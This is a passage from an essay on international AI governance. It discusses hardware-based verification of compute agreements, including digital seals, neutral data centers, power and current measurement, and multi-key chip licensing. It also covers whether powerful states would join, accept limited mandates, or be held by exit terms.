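AI may also offer a way to check compliance that chemical and nuclear inspectors have never had. In the scheme by Harack and colleagues, a data center would produce digital seals as it worked, which could later prove that nobody had altered its records. The operator would then take the real data to a neutral data center that both sides had inspected. Software whose code both sides had read would test the data, report only whether it complied, and delete it. If the software couldn't settle a question, a human assessor could examine part of the data and send out only a yes or no.

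Such a scheme would remove several ways for members to pressure the body, since both governments would see the result for themselves and would have less need to trust its head or a rival's laboratory. Engineers are working on the components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a device that would record traffic between a data center and the outside world for later checking.

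The technology is not ready, however. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter can't by itself confirm that a declared computation ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a finer measurement, the current flowing into the chip. Harack and colleagues say that the neutral data center faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Their scheme also can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, which AI agents now use routinely.

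If hardware-based verification worked, governments would argue about who writes the tests and who holds the keys. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only with a license that several key holders must approve. If all of them must agree, each has a veto, as under a consensus rule, and destroying one key would stop every future license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to require approval from only a majority of a chosen group of governments, but nobody has built a detailed version.

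Automated checks would also help the United States and China much more than they would help Ghana or Peru. A government can confirm a result for itself only if it has engineers who can read the code and take apart the hardware.

### Whether powerful states would join

All these remedies may fail because powerful states won't join a body they can't steer. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council, among others, will join an agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests. The ICC's prosecutor is more independent than the head of any verification body, and the United States, China and Russia are not members of the court. The problem is worse for AI, because an agency without the United States and China could inspect only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

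A government can't keep the ability to steer the verification body for itself alone. If Washington could soften a report about an American company, Beijing would demand the same privilege, and then neither could learn much from a report clearing the other's companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that countries may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. A government that mostly intends to comply, and badly wants to know whether its rival does, should therefore be willing to give up some control.

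The Chemical Weapons Convention gives this argument some support. The United States, Russia and China all accepted challenge inspections that no single government can stop. But no member has ever requested one, so the three have never had to submit to one. The argument is also weaker for governments that think they can learn enough about their rivals by spying.

Powerful members would find an independent body less threatening if its mandate were limited. The United States, Russia and China all host monitoring stations for the test-ban organization, whose staff report on tremors but don't judge whether anyone broke the treaty. An AI body might start with one question, such as whether any training run exceeded the agreed limit, and have no power to punish. It could still have full powers from the first day, in the sense that inspectors would have everything they need to answer that question.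 In negotiations, it would be better to give up penalties first, then the range of activities covered, and the staff's independence last, because states could still believe a small independent body but would find it hard to believe anything reported by a large agency that one government controls.

Exit terms are the hardest to get right, because an easy exit makes it safer to join but also lets members steer the body by threatening to leave. A country with three-quarters of the world's AI computing power could ask for a gentler report while mentioning its right to withdraw. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences.

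Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could place some of their AI chips in data centers on neutral territory, so that a country that left the agreement would lose them. Each side would gradually increase the share of its chips held there, in step with the other. Neither would have to risk much at the beginning, when it had little reason to trust the inspectors, and each would have more to lose by leaving as the agreement aged. Either government could still leave, and one close to a decisive lead in AI might consider the loss of its chips minor.
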